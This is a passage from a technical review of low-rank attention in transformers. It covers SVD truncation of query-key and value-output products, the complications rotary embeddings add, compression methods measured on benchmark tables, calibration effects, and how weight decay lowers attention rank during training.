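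Abdali and colleagues take the text into account when applying the Eckart–Young theorem. They choose the low-rank replacement X for a head's key matrix K that minimizes the error in the scores, ‖QK^T − QX^T‖, where the rows of Q are the queries. With C = Q^T Q, this error equals ‖(K − X)C^{1/2}‖, so the theorem applies to KC^{1/2} instead of K. The weighting accounts for unevenly distributed queries, but the error still includes differences that the softmax would cancel, and it doesn't measure how the model uses the tokens it attends to.

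A large singular value does not show that a direction is useful. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) states the Eckart–Young theorem for a head's query-key product, then weakens the directions with the largest singular values to try to reduce hallucinations in vision-language models.

Outside attention, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) shows that a smaller matrix error can come with a larger increase in loss. Removing the 20% of directions with the smallest singular values from the unembedding matrix raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing 20% at random, although random removal always leaves at least as large an error in the matrix. Removing the directions with the smallest estimated effect on the predictions raised the loss by 0.07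 to 0.28 nats less than random removal. Each removed component was replaced with its average over sample text, so the increases in loss came from losing the component's variation, not from a shift in its average.

### How SVD-Attention ranks directions

SVD-Attention, the method of Sanyal and colleagues, ranks the directions of each query-key product by a score that combines the weights with sample text. Let a_i be the overlap of attending token i with the left singular direction, and b_j the overlap of attended token j with the right one. The score of a direction with singular value σ is

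σ √(Var(a) Var(b)),

where Var is the variance across the tokens of a text, averaged over the sample. The square root makes this the singular value times the geometric mean of the two variances.

The direction adds σ a_i b_j to the numerator of the attention score, and the softmax cancels this term if b_j is the same for all attended tokens. In the two-token example above, both tokens overlap equally with the stronger right direction, so that direction scores 0. The weaker one scores 1, and SVD-Attention would correctly keep it.

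The query-side variance is harder to justify. If the tokens in the same toy head are (1, 0, 0) and (2, 3, 0), both overlap equally with the weaker left direction, so Var(a) is zero and the weaker direction scores 0. Yet for every query, that direction raises one token's attention score by 1.5 and lowers the other's by 1.5, a difference the softmax does not cancel. Replacing Var(a) with the average of a² fixes the problem, because σ² times the average of a² times Var(b) equals the average squared change the direction makes to the attention scores after each row's mean is subtracted. In the example, the corrected score is 1.5.

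The correction could matter in practice because queries have a large component that is common to all tokens in a layer. Fan puts its share of the query at 57% in Qwen3-0.6B and 61% in Qwen3-4B. An attention sink may depend on such a component, since nearly every query has to give the same token a high attention score.

SVD-Attention chooses a head's rank by sorting its directions by score and keeping the smallest number whose scores add up to at least 1 − ε of the total. Every head in a cut has the same threshold ε, but the rank can vary between heads. The scores are not squared before they are summed, so ε = 0.3 can remove much less than 30% of the sum of squares. If the scores fall off exponentially, it removes only about a tenth.

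This choice can never give a lower matrix error than keeping the largest singular values. Its spectral-norm error is the largest singular value it discards, which could be σ_1. Sanyal and colleagues accept this because a direction with a large singular value that the softmax cancels would take up part of the rank without affecting attention.

### What the cuts cost

Sanyal and colleagues removed singular directions from seven trained models without retraining them. Their clearest results come from models that answer a question by marking a passage of text. These answers are scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows results on the question set SQuAD 2.0 for RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model with a head dimension of 64. The directions were removed from the last four layers, which are layers 8 to 11 when counting from zero.

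| ε | Mean directions kept, of 64 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 64 | 83.01 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 83.24 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 83.09 |
| 0.3 | 29 | 82.85 |

Removing 35 of 64 directions from the average head in these layers lowers F1 by 0.16 points. At the same ε of 0.3, removing directions from layers 0 to 3 lowers F1 to 77.06, and removing them from layers 4 to 7 lowers it to 52.23. The gap is widest in MiniLM, a smaller model, on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. F1 is 55.58 after removing directions from the model's last three layers and 5.94 after removing them from three other layers.

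Using sample text to rank the directions makes a large difference in RoBERTa. The unmodified model has an F1 of 70.81 on NewsQA. When directions are removed from layers 4 to 7 at ε = 0.3, F1 is 59.77 with the SVD-Attention ranking and 20.73 with ranking by singular value alone, even though the latter keeps roughly ten more directions per head. This is strong evidence that some directions with small singular values matter in these layers. In the image classifier ViT-B, the advantage of using sample images is much smaller, growing from 0.10 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 0.1 to 0.74 at ε = 0.3.

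In ViT-B, too, the number of removable directions is a poor guide to where a cut is safe. All ViT-B layers are the same size, so computation falls in proportion to the number of directions removed. The cuts in the table use ε = 0.1.

| Layers cut | Accuracy on ImageNet | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.08% | 0 |
| 0–2 | 77.22% | 2.47% |
| 3–5 | 77.92% | 1.09% |
| 6–8 | 77.94% | 0.76% |
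| 9–11 | 71.63% | 0.62% |
| All 12 | 47.89% | 4.94% |

Accuracy fell the most when directions were removed from layers 9 to 11, even though these layers lost the fewest. The same ε removes different numbers of directions from different layers, so comparisons between layers mix the number of directions removed with their importance. Sanyal and colleagues say that their score identifies the most redundant layers, and for ViT-B they pick layers 6 to 8. By the score alone, layers 0 to 2 have over three times as many removable directions. The researchers seem to have used the accuracy results to choose the layers, which weakens the claim that the score predicts which layers can be cut safely. The evidence that the score ranks directions well within a head is much stronger.

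ViT-B loses 3.14 points at ε = 0.1 in layers 6 to 8, but only another 1.08 by ε = 0.3. Because most of the loss appears by ε = 0.1, it may not come from the removed directions. ViT-B has query and key biases, which the query-key product leaves out. If the new query and key matrices were used with the old biases, the biases would be in the wrong coordinates. Running the rewritten heads at ε = 0, which removes no directions, would reveal any such error.

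Some tasks also depend too little on attention to show that the removed directions are unused. A DistilBERT model that sorts film reviews into five grades scores 49.95% unmodified. Raising ε to 1 in all six layers leaves each head with at most one of its 64 directions, and the model still scores 38.2%.

The choice of directions hardly depends on the sample text. In RoBERTa's last four layers, F1 varies by only 0.25 points as the sample grows from 100 to 19,548 examples. In MiniLM, a single example gives the same F1 as 256. When Sanyal and colleagues chose directions for RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on NewsQA, pruning the last four layers lowered F1 by 1.7 points from a baseline of 57.95. If idle directions serve other texts, as Lee argues, the loss should be larger when the text changes. These results are evidence against that for this pair of question sets, at least in late layers. However,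 news articles and the encyclopedia articles used in SQuAD are fairly similar kinds of text.

### Cutting a head that uses rotary embeddings

Llama-2-7B is the only one of the seven models with RoPE. Its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token, is 5.47 on Wikipedia text. At ε = 0.1, removing singular directions from layers 8 to 11 raises it to 5.58, and removing them from layers 4 to 7 raises it to 8.11. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy falls from 45.30% to 44.65% with the first cut and to 40.85% with the second. The cut in layers 8 to 11 does more harm on TruthfulQA, where a measure of overlap with reference answers drops from 0.536 to 0.495.

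What these numbers measure is less clear than for RoBERTa. SVD-Attention decomposes W_Q W_K^T = UΣV^T and replaces the two matrices with

W_Q* = U_r √Σ_r and W_K* = V_r √Σ_r,

where r marks the retained directions. The model then rotates the new queries and keys as usual. Without RoPE, this gives exactly the truncated product. With RoPE, as explained earlier, the change of coordinates alone alters the scores at nonzero distances.

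For example, suppose a head has a single rotating plane, W_Q has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and W_K is the identity matrix. The rewriting replaces both matrices with one that has rows (√3, 0) and (0, 1), which gives the same product at distance zero. At a distance where the plane has turned by 90 degrees, the original product has rows (0, 3) and (−1, 0), but the new one has rows (0, √3) and (−√3, 0). In a head with many planes, the rewriting can also move information from a plane that turns slowly to one that turns by a radian per token. *FPTQuant* (2025), a method for storing weights at lower precision, avoids both effects by allowing only changes of coordinates that commute with RoPE.

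Sanyal and colleagues describe their method as an approximation under RoPE and give a bound on its error. If q and k are the original query and key and q* and k* the new ones, the score before division by √d_h changes by at most

‖q − q*‖ ‖k‖ + ‖q*‖ ‖k − k*‖.

Distance does not appear in the inequality because rotations preserve length. As they note, the argument relies on RoPE acting in the original head coordinates, but their new matrices use the coordinates of the singular directions. The inequality remains true but no longer measures the effect of truncation. In the one-plane head, the token (1, 0) has the query (3, 0) before the rewriting and (1.73, 0) after it, so ‖q − q*‖ is 1.27 even though no direction has been removed.

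Projecting on the residual-stream side repairs this:

W_Q* = U_r U_r^T W_Q and W_K* = V_r V_r^T W_K.

These projections remove the unwanted directions from each token vector before it enters the head, and the head's own coordinates stay as they were. The product at distance D becomes

U_r U_r^T (W_Q R_D W_K^T) V_r V_r^T.

At D = 0 this is the truncated product, as intended. If the original product has rank d_h and every direction is kept, the projections leave W_Q and W_K unchanged, so the scores are the same at every distance. The error bound therefore measures only the effect of the removed directions. Queries and keys keep all d_h entries, so the repair saves no memory, but this doesn't matter when testing which directions are important.

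The singular directions are still ranked by their values at distance zero. In the earlier example of a head with one rotating plane, the singular values are 9 and 1 at distance zero, and 3 and 3 after a quarter turn. Removing the weaker direction discards 1 of 82 units of energy at distance zero. After a quarter turn, the same cut removes the whole product, because each strong direction is then linked only to a weak one. A ranking for a RoPE head should therefore average over the distances at which the head attends.

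Removing whole planes is another way to keep a cut compatible with the rotation. In *RACE*, Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2026) consider cuts that drop some query and key coordinates. They prove that, provided every plane actually rotates, dropping coordinates before the rotation is equivalent to dropping them afterwards if and only if the two coordinates of each plane are both kept or both dropped. If only one is dropped, the rotation can no longer carry its contents into the other. Sanyal and colleagues mention whole planes as a possible extension of their own method.

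They also argue from the Llama results that the approximation works, since if it failed under rotation, both groups of layers should have been damaged. But the heads in layers 4 to 7 may depend more on exact positions than those in layers 8 to 11. If the experiment used the new matrices as written, the rise in perplexity to 8.11 could come from the missing directions, the changed coordinates, or both. A run at ε = 0 would separate the two causes here as well.

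### Cuts that damaged the model

Other experiments found much more harm, but they cut different objects.

| Study | What it cut | Where | Size of the cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and colleagues | Query-key product of each head | 4 of 12 layers, RoBERTa-base | 29 of 64 directions kept | F1 down 0.16 |
| Qasim and colleagues | Key and value projections | All layers, two small language models | 32 of 64 kept | At most 15% of generated tokens match |
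| Fan | W_Q and W_K of a whole layer | All layers, Qwen3-0.6B | 512 of 1,024 kept | Loss up 0.15 bits per byte |
| *Small Singular Values Matter* | One type of layer-wide matrix at a time | All layers, Pythia-410M | One tenth removed | Harm greatest for the largest singular values |

Qasim and colleagues truncated the key and value projections of SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B to the same rank throughout each model. They did not truncate the query-key product, whose effective rank they had measured. At the full rank of 64, the generated text matched the original exactly. At rank 32, the retained directions held over 95% of the energy, but only 5% to 15% of the tokens matched the original. Qasim and colleagues conclude that low rank helps explain how attention works but can't be used for compression without degrading the output.

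Their measures probably exaggerate the damage, because once a model generates one different token, everything after it can differ too. They also report a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 10.9 at rank 32, which measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. They found similar divergences, from 7.5 to 14.1, when they deleted tokens from the cache by five methods, only one of which simply keeps the most recent tokens. Yet in SmolLM2, keeping only the last 32 tokens raised perplexity from 26.5 to 135.4, an increase in loss of just 1.6 nats. The divergences may therefore mostly compare predictions made after the two texts already differed. Perplexity at rank 32 would be a fairer measure of the damage, which might still be severe.

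The number of layers accounts for another part of the disagreement. When Sanyal and colleagues cut all 12 layers of ViT-B at once, accuracy also fell sharply, by 33.2 points, even though ε was only 0.1. The losses from four separate cuts, of three layers each, added up to 19.6 points. Errors from one layer pass into the next and compound, so the loss from cutting a few layers can't be scaled up to predict the loss for the whole model.

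Fan truncated the query, key and value matrices of whole layers in Qwen3-0.6B, whose loss is about 0.90 bits per byte of text before truncation. Truncating W_Q and W_K to rank 48 added 1.92 bits, and truncating W_V to the same rank added 4.62. Rank 48 is a far harsher cut here than any in RoBERTa, because all 16 query heads in a layer must read from the same 48 dimensions. The greater harm from truncating W_V is consistent with its flatter spectrum, since rank 48 discards a larger share of its energy. Even at rank 512, half the width of the model, truncating W_Q and W_K added 0.15 bits, about a sixth of the original loss. Fan ranked the directions without using sample text, so a better choice of 512 directions might have increased the loss less. Qwen3's normalization of queries and keys may add to the harm, because it scales up whatever remains of a query after truncation.

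*Small Singular Values Matter* sorted the singular values of each layer-wide matrix in Pythia-410M into ten equal groups and zeroed one group at a time in every layer. For the query, key and value matrices, removing the largest tenth did the most harm, and the harm declined down the spectrum, although smaller singular values still contributed. For W_O, only a few singular values had much effect. So for attention in this model, ranking the groups by singular value roughly matches their order of importance. In the feed-forward layers, however, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing some of the middle groups.

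Removing small singular values did more harm after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. The same study fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions and removed the smallest tenth of singular values from all matrices except the embeddings. Removal before fine-tuning made no detectable difference to the final accuracy, but removal afterwards reduced it sharply. The later version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that after fine-tuning the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups. Because the BERT cuts included the feed-forward layers, they do not show how much of the effect comes from attention. They may still explain why ranking by singular value failed so badly in RoBERTa, which Sanyal and colleagues cut after it had been fine-tuned on question answering. Repeating the comparison on RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning would test this.

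Removing singular directions only from selected heads can preserve performance even when removing them uniformly does not. Qasim and colleagues recommend reducing rank only in the few heads with nearly one direction. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* tests a broader version of this idea, truncating a head's W_Q or W_K only if the matrix needs few directions to capture most of the energy on sample text. Each truncated matrix approximates the original in the same head coordinates, which avoids the change-of-basis problem under RoPE. The models maintained their performance on LongBench, a set of 21 long-text benchmarks. More singular values could be removed from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than from the other models because its query and key biases, which truncation leaves in place, are large compared with its weights.

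## Compression methods that shorten the head dimension

Compression methods make a model smaller by giving its heads narrower matrices, so that queries, keys or values have, for example, 96 entries instead of 128. Setting singular values to zero without narrowing the matrices doesn't reduce the model's size. Most of these methods narrow the heads in every layer and don't retrain the model afterwards, so their results are evidence of how much rank can be removed from heads throughout a model without much harm to its performance.

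*The Truth Is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced LASER, an early method that replaces selected weight matrices with low-rank approximations. Large rank reductions in late feed-forward layers often improved accuracy, but reductions in attention matrices mostly lowered it. LASER decomposes whole-layer matrices and ranks directions by singular value alone. Later methods use sample text to choose which directions to keep, and several work on one head's product at a time.

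In *LatentLLM*, Koike-Akino, Chen and colleagues (2025) shrank all the linear layers of the language model OPT-6.7B by 20%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.9 to 67,518 with an ordinary singular value decomposition, but only to 13.5 when they weighted the decomposition by how the layers' inputs vary, as measured on sample text.

### One decomposition for values and outputs

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *MoDeGPT*, treat W_V and W_O as a single object. Let the rows of X be the token vectors that a head reads on a calibration text, and let C = X^T X. This matrix is the covariance of the inputs, up to scale, except that the mean stays in. Replacing the product M = W_V W_O by a matrix M̂ of rank r causes the error

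‖X(M − M̂)‖² = ‖C^{1/2}(M − M̂)‖²,

where C^{1/2} is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best choice keeps the r largest singular values of C^{1/2}M. If C^{1/2}M = UΣV^T, the new factors are

W_V* = C^{-1/2} U_r and W_O* = Σ_r V_r^T,

and the error is the sum of the squared singular values left out. As with QK, a head whose OV product has a perfectly flat spectrum can therefore still be compressible if tokens vary much more in some directions than in others.

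For a model with d = 4,096 and d_h = 128, the two factors of one head have 2 × 4,096 × 128 = 1,048,576 parameters. At r = 96 they have 786,432, which is 25% fewer. The cached value vectors also become 25% shorter.

Decomposing W_V by itself is much less efficient. With 32 heads, the stacked W_V of a layer is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, and a rank-r version needs two factors with 2 × 4,096 × r entries. A 25% saving therefore limits r to 1,536, while the joint method keeps 32 × 96 = 3,072 value dimensions for the same saving. Koike-Akino and colleagues recover part of the difference by inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two factors, which leaves their product unchanged. They choose the matrix so that one factor contains an r-by-r identity matrix, which needs no storage. This removes r² parameters and raises the rank allowed at a 25% saving to 2,048.

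*FLAT-LLM* (Tian, Solgi and colleagues, 2025) also shortens W_V and W_O together, but it keeps the directions along which a head's value vectors vary most, regardless of how strongly W_O scales each one. Suppose one value coordinate has a spread of 3 and an output gain of 1, another has a spread of 2 and an output gain of 5, and only one can be kept. FLAT-LLM keeps the first, which contributes 3 to the output, and drops the second, which contributes 10. Decomposing the weighted product would keep the second.

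The weighted error is also limited because it counts every token equally, although the head's output depends mainly on the tokens it attends to. Compression can therefore keep a direction that matters only for rarely attended tokens and discard one that the head copies all the time.

### Queries and keys under rotary embeddings

In a model without RoPE, the same method works for QK, with C^{1/2} on both sides of the product because the query and the key are both computed from the text. RoPE applies a rotation between W_Q and W_K, and this rotation no longer matches the head's coordinates once a decomposition has mixed them. OV avoids this problem because RoPE applies no rotation between W_V and W_O.

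Lin and colleagues respond by keeping some of a head's existing query and key coordinates and deleting the rest. They score coordinate k by multiplying the lengths of the k-th columns of C_Q^{1/2} and C_K^{1/2}, where C_Q and C_K are computed like C but from the rotated queries and keys. The squared length of each column is the k-th diagonal entry of C_Q or C_K, so the score is, up to a constant, the typical size of the query coordinate times the typical size of the key coordinate. *LaMoC* (Odema and Song, 2026) uses the same rule with modified statistics.

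Selecting coordinates is cruder than finding new directions. If a QK product has a single direction spread evenly over 128 coordinates, keeping 96 of them reduces every score at distance zero by a quarter, while a decomposition could keep that direction and lose nothing. Lin and colleagues know the OV error exactly, but for QK they prove only an upper bound. That bound depends on the total energy of the queries and keys, so it stays the same even if the deleted coordinates contribute almost nothing.

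They also assume that selecting coordinates before the rotation is equivalent to selecting them afterwards. Tenison and colleagues proved that this requires keeping or dropping both coordinates of each rotating plane. The algorithm, as printed, ranks coordinates individually and doesn't enforce this. In planes that rotate quickly, the rotation gives both coordinates about the same average size, so their scores will often be close, but the algorithm can still keep one and drop the other.

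Tian and colleagues compress queries and keys separately. For each head, they find the r directions along which the queries vary most, compute only the token's r coordinates along those directions, and expand them back to the original d_h coordinates before the rotation. They do the same for the keys. This is compatible with RoPE, but the expansion matrix adds parameters. For d = 4,096, d_h = 128 and r = 96, one head's compressed W_Q and its expansion matrix have 405,504 parameters in total, 22.7% fewer than the original 524,288. The method can also waste rank on a query direction that no key matches.

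Koike-Akino and colleagues decompose QK jointly, but across all the heads of a layer. They choose one set of residual stream directions for all the queries to read from and another for all the keys, minimizing the total squared error in the scores before the softmax. They fix one set, solve for the other, and alternate for eight rounds. Each head's queries and keys keep their full length, so success shows that the heads of a layer read overlapping directions, but not that the rank of any single head could be reduced. *QSVD* (2025) shares directions among queries, keys and values in vision-language models, but a simple version of this sharing did worse than joint QK compression in Koike-Akino and colleagues' tests.

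They found that compressing values and outputs jointly was no better than compressing them separately, and they attribute this to a loss function that leaves out the attention weights. Another possible cause is that their scheme makes all heads share directions, which Lin and colleagues do not require. Heads that copy different information may have few directions in common. The high stable rank that Fan measured in a layer-wide value matrix fits this explanation.

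### Attention's share of a whole-model cut

Published compression ratios usually combine attention with the feed-forward layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, the QK and OV factors each hold 16.6% of a layer's weights, and the feed-forward matrices hold the other 66.8%. Shortening every head from 128 to 96 in both products therefore removes only 8.3% of the layer's weights. The table shows results for a nominal 20% cut to the whole model. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, and accuracy is averaged over six multiple-choice tasks.

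| Method | Model | Removed from attention, on average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | 20% of QK and OV dimensions | Perplexity 5.12 | 6.16 |
| Tian and colleagues, QK untouched | LLaMA-2-7B | About 24% of OV dimensions | Perplexity 5.11 | 6.70 |
| Tian and colleagues, QK also cut | LLaMA-2-7B | About 20% of QK and OV dimensions | Perplexity 5.11 | 6.34 |
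| Koike-Akino and colleagues | OPT-6.7B | About 43% of the directions that a layer's queries and keys read | Perplexity 10.9 | 11.5 |
| Odema and Song | Llama-3.1-8B | 20% of QK and OV dimensions | Accuracy 72.4% | 63.0% |

The shares marked "about" are this report's estimates from the parameter counts, assuming that each method cuts evenly across the matrices it compresses. The 43% is so high because the identity matrices and the shared directions save storage without shortening the head.

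None of these results isolates the effect of compressing attention. Lin and colleagues compressed the parts of LLaMA-2-7B one at a time and found that most of the rise in perplexity came from the feed-forward layers, which are also the largest part. Adjusted for size, QK was the most sensitive, scoring 0.121 against 0.095 for OV and 0.094 for the feed-forward layers, so by this measure OV tolerates a larger cut than QK. However, they compressed OV with the optimal decomposition and QK with the cruder selection of coordinates, so the comparison cannot show that QK has less rank to spare.

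At the same total saving, Tian and colleagues report a perplexity of 6.34 when QK is included in the cut and 6.70 when it is not. This difference doesn't establish that QK is easier to compress than OV, because the damage from a cut usually grows faster than its size. Removing the first 20% from QK may do less damage than raising the cut elsewhere from 20% to 24%, even if QK is the more sensitive product. Settling the question would require cutting QK and OV by the same amounts, with equally good methods and the feed-forward layers left alone.

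Layers also differ in how much they can be compressed. At a 30% cut of LLaMA-2-7B, Lin and colleagues got a perplexity of 9.06 when they cut all layers equally and 7.51 when they cut less from the layers that change the residual stream most. One layer could lose up to 82% of its parameters with little effect on accuracy. They cut a layer's heads and its feed-forward matrices by the same percentage, so the results don't show which of the two can be compressed more.

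Odema and Song tested whether giving more weight to coordinates where a small change has a large effect on the loss improves the choice of directions. In models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, this lowers perplexity by about 2.5% on average compared with Lin and colleagues' method. But after a 20% cut, the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B is almost the same with both methods, at 62.97% and 62.96%. Either the variation of the activations already identifies most of the important directions, or treating each coordinate's gradient separately is too coarse to find the rest.

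### Dividing rank between keys and values

Studies of the key-value cache leave the feed-forward layers intact, so they measure losses in attention alone. In *S4R*, Han, Wu and Tu (2026) compress the cache separately for each prompt. They use a sample of the prompt's tokens to find the strongest directions of the keys and values across all heads of a layer, and they store every token after the first four as coefficients along those directions. They also test moving rank from keys to values while keeping the total constant. With 1,024 dimensions per layer and a fifth of the cache kept, an even split gives keys and values about 204 directions each, and a ratio of 1 to 1.5 gives keys 163 and values 245. The table shows average scores on LongBench.

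| Model | Uncompressed | Equal ranks | Keys to values 1 : 1.5 | Keys to values 1 : 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.58 | 28.09 | 28.17 | 28.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.62 | 47.79 | 48.08 | 48.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.18 | 53.03 | 52.89 | 52.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.37 | 53.19 | 54.09 | 53.81 |

Three of the four models do best when values get one and a half times as many directions as keys, though the gain ranges from 0.9 points in Qwen2.5-14B to only 0.08 in Llama-3.2-1B. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, does best with an even split. The majority result agrees with the lower effective rank of keys in *SD-Cache* and *AttSVD*, but *PuzzleKV* did better with slightly more rank for keys than for values. The *PuzzleKV* experiment kept far fewer directions than S4R, and S4R stores the first four tokens, which often act as attention sinks, in full. Both differences could make key errors less harmful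 in S4R. The results concern cached vectors for particular prompts, so they don't directly give the best ranks for the QK and OV products.

Han and colleagues also compare their method with Palu (2024), which factorizes the key and value weights once and uses the result for every prompt. With 40% of the cache kept, Palu scores 82.2 on the long-text test RULER, while S4R scores 93.6 and the uncompressed model scores 94.0. With 20% kept, Palu's LongBench score on Qwen3-4B falls from 49.6 to 3.4, while S4R scores 47.8. S4R still scores 45.6 without its full-precision sink tokens, so they account for little of the gap.

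A fifth of the cached dimensions is thus nearly enough for one prompt if the directions suit that prompt. This supports Lee's proposal that different texts use different directions, but the two methods also differ in how they group heads and how many tokens they attend to, so it is not a clean test.

### Calibration text and rare functions

Any method that measures variation on a sample favors the directions common in that sample. Odema and Song used Lin and colleagues' method to compress Qwen3-4B by 20%, choosing what to keep based on either Wikipedia text or Alpaca, a set of instructions. With Wikipedia text, the model's perplexity on other Wikipedia text was 12.28, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 72.6% to 46.3%. With Alpaca, the perplexity was worse, at 16.75, but the MMLU accuracy was higher, at 53.6%. Both versions were compressed by the same amount, so part of the loss in each case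 comes from the choice of text, not from a lack of spare rank. Methods calibrated on Wikipedia look especially good when measured by perplexity on Wikipedia, and they include three of the four in the table of whole-model results.

Sanyal and colleagues removed QK directions from the last layers of RoBERTa and found that the results depended much less on the sample. They used two question sets that were more alike than an encyclopedia and a list of instructions, and they did not change the feed-forward layers.

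Rare functions are the most likely to be lost. Lin and colleagues calibrate on 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens (262,144 tokens in total), so a direction that a head uses once in 100,000 tokens would appear two or three times. Even if, whenever it appeared, it were ten times as strong as a direction that is always active, it would have only a thousandth of that direction's energy, and the method would drop it early.

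Average benchmark scores can also hide large losses. A 40% cut with Odema and Song's method lowers Qwen3-4B's average on six tasks from 71.3% to 44.0%. Guessing would score about 33%, so the model keeps only about 28% of its advantage over chance. On MMLU, where each question has four options, it scores 24.8%, no better than guessing. A function that the six tasks don't test could disappear without changing the average.

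## Training experiments that change the rank

Truncation and compression are applied after training. If removing a direction does harm, that may be because information happened to be stored there that could have been stored elsewhere. Changing the rank during training avoids this problem because the rest of the model can adapt. Researchers have done this by varying weight decay, which lowers the rank indirectly, and by making heads narrower or wider.

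### Why weight decay acts on rank

In its simplest form, weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ is the decay strength. If W_Q W_K^T = UΣV^T is the singular value decomposition of the product, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

σ_1 + σ_2 + … = tr(U^T W_Q W_K^T V) ≤ ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ ≤ ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²).

All three quantities are equal when the factors are balanced, with each having singular values √σ_k. The minimum penalty for a given product is therefore λ times the sum of its singular values, or nuclear norm.

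A penalty on σ² becomes flat near zero, so it shrinks weak directions without removing them. The penalty λσ has slope λ however small σ is, so a direction is worth keeping only if increasing its σ from zero lowers the loss by more than λ per unit.

Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the two penalized losses have matching local minima, as long as the product stays within the head's rank limit. They also show that the factors become balanced long before training reaches a minimum. Let G be the negative gradient of the unpenalized loss with respect to the product. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

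dW_Q/dt = G W_K − λW_Q and dW_K/dt = G^T W_Q − λW_K.

The derivatives of W_Q^T W_Q and W_K^T W_K then contain the same terms in G, which cancel in the derivative of the difference Δ = W_Q^T W_Q − W_K^T W_K. This leaves dΔ/dt = −2λΔ, so the imbalance Δ shrinks exponentially for any loss.

The effect on rank is easiest to see in a linear network with two factors and inputs that vary equally and independently in all directions. Suppose the best unpenalized product has singular values s. With half the squared error as the loss, each singular value σ of the learned product minimizes ½(s − σ)² + λσ, so σ = s − λ if s > λ and σ = 0 otherwise. The table uses λ = 0.4 and includes s/(1 + λ), the result for a single matrix under the same decay.

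| Target singular value | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two factors | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Single matrix | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

When the matrix is a product of two factors, its rank falls from 5 to 3 and its participation ratio falls from 3.1 to 2.0. Both stay the same for a single matrix, because weight decay scales all its singular values equally.

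Language models are rarely trained with this simple penalty. Their usual optimizer, AdamW, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size but doesn't divide the decay. Once the weights stop changing, this is equivalent to a penalty whose strength is λ times the typical gradient size. That size differs between weights, so a decay of 0.1 doesn't mean that singular values below 0.1 vanish. The exact cancellation in the balance argument also fails, so experiments are needed to test whether the theory describes real training.

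### Lower rank in small language models

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with AdamW to recall which of 20 tokens had been paired with a given token. The factors of each product became balanced, and this happened faster under stronger weight decay. Stronger decay also lowered the pseudo-rank of both the query-key and output-value products, as it did in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

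Their language models have 125 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads, each of dimension 64. They trained the models on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, and set weight decay separately for the attention and feed-forward layers. The average pseudo-ranks of QK and OV both fell as attention decay rose. The table gives test perplexity for three of the five feed-forward decay settings.

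| Feed-forward decay | Attention decay 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 12.01 | 11.98 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.71 | 11.68 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.65 | 11.62 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

In every row, an attention decay of 0.1 noticeably lowers the rank but gives the lowest perplexity, a small improvement over no attention decay. Raising the decay to 0.25 makes perplexity slightly worse, but at most 0.03 worse than with none. The damage in these runs is tiny, although the paper's abstract warns that low rank can damage language models. Neither change in perplexity is necessarily due to rank, since decay also affects how quickly the weights move during training.

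Retraining large models was too expensive, so the researchers checked the released weights of Llama 2 7B. W_Q and W_K show the same signs of balance described earlier for W_V and W_O. Matching columns in each layer's first head mostly have nearly the same length, and the sum of the product's singular values almost equals half the sum of the factors' squared entries.

That last comparison is weak evidence that training balanced the factors, because an untrained head would give nearly the same result. For random factors of equal scale with Llama 2's dimensions, the product's sum of singular values is about 99% of half the sum of the factors' squared entries, by an estimate made for this report. The match between individual columns is better evidence if their lengths vary widely, since untrained columns all have about the same length. Even perfect balance shows only that weight decay acts on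 the sum of singular values, and the decay may still be too weak to remove many directions.

### Near-full rank in OLMo 2

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* repeated the test with larger, more recent designs. The main series consists of OLMo-2-1B models with a head dimension of 128, trained on 20 tokens per parameter with weight decays from 0 to 1.0. Both products stay at nearly full rank at the default decay of 0.1, but at 1.0 the average pseudo-rank of QK is roughly half as high, while OV is still close to full. The contrast is even clearer in models of the Llama 2 design, where the OV pseudo-rank hardly changes up to a decay of 1.0, then collapses at higher values as performance drops sharply.

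Halving the pseudo-rank of the query-key product did not visibly harm the OLMo models. Their average accuracy on five standard benchmarks was 49% at a weight decay of 0.1 and 50% at 1.0. After fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets, the model pretrained at 1.0 performed best. Pretraining loss was lowest at 0.6, which is also well above the default.

Longer training changes the effect of weight decay. With 140 tokens per parameter, raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increases the pretraining loss from 2.61 to 2.71 and lowers benchmark accuracy from 61% to 56%. The model pretrained with a decay of 0.3 performs best after fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a model trained on more text can make use of more attention directions. However, strong decay also shrinks the weights in the feed-forward layers, so the extra loss may not come from attention at all.

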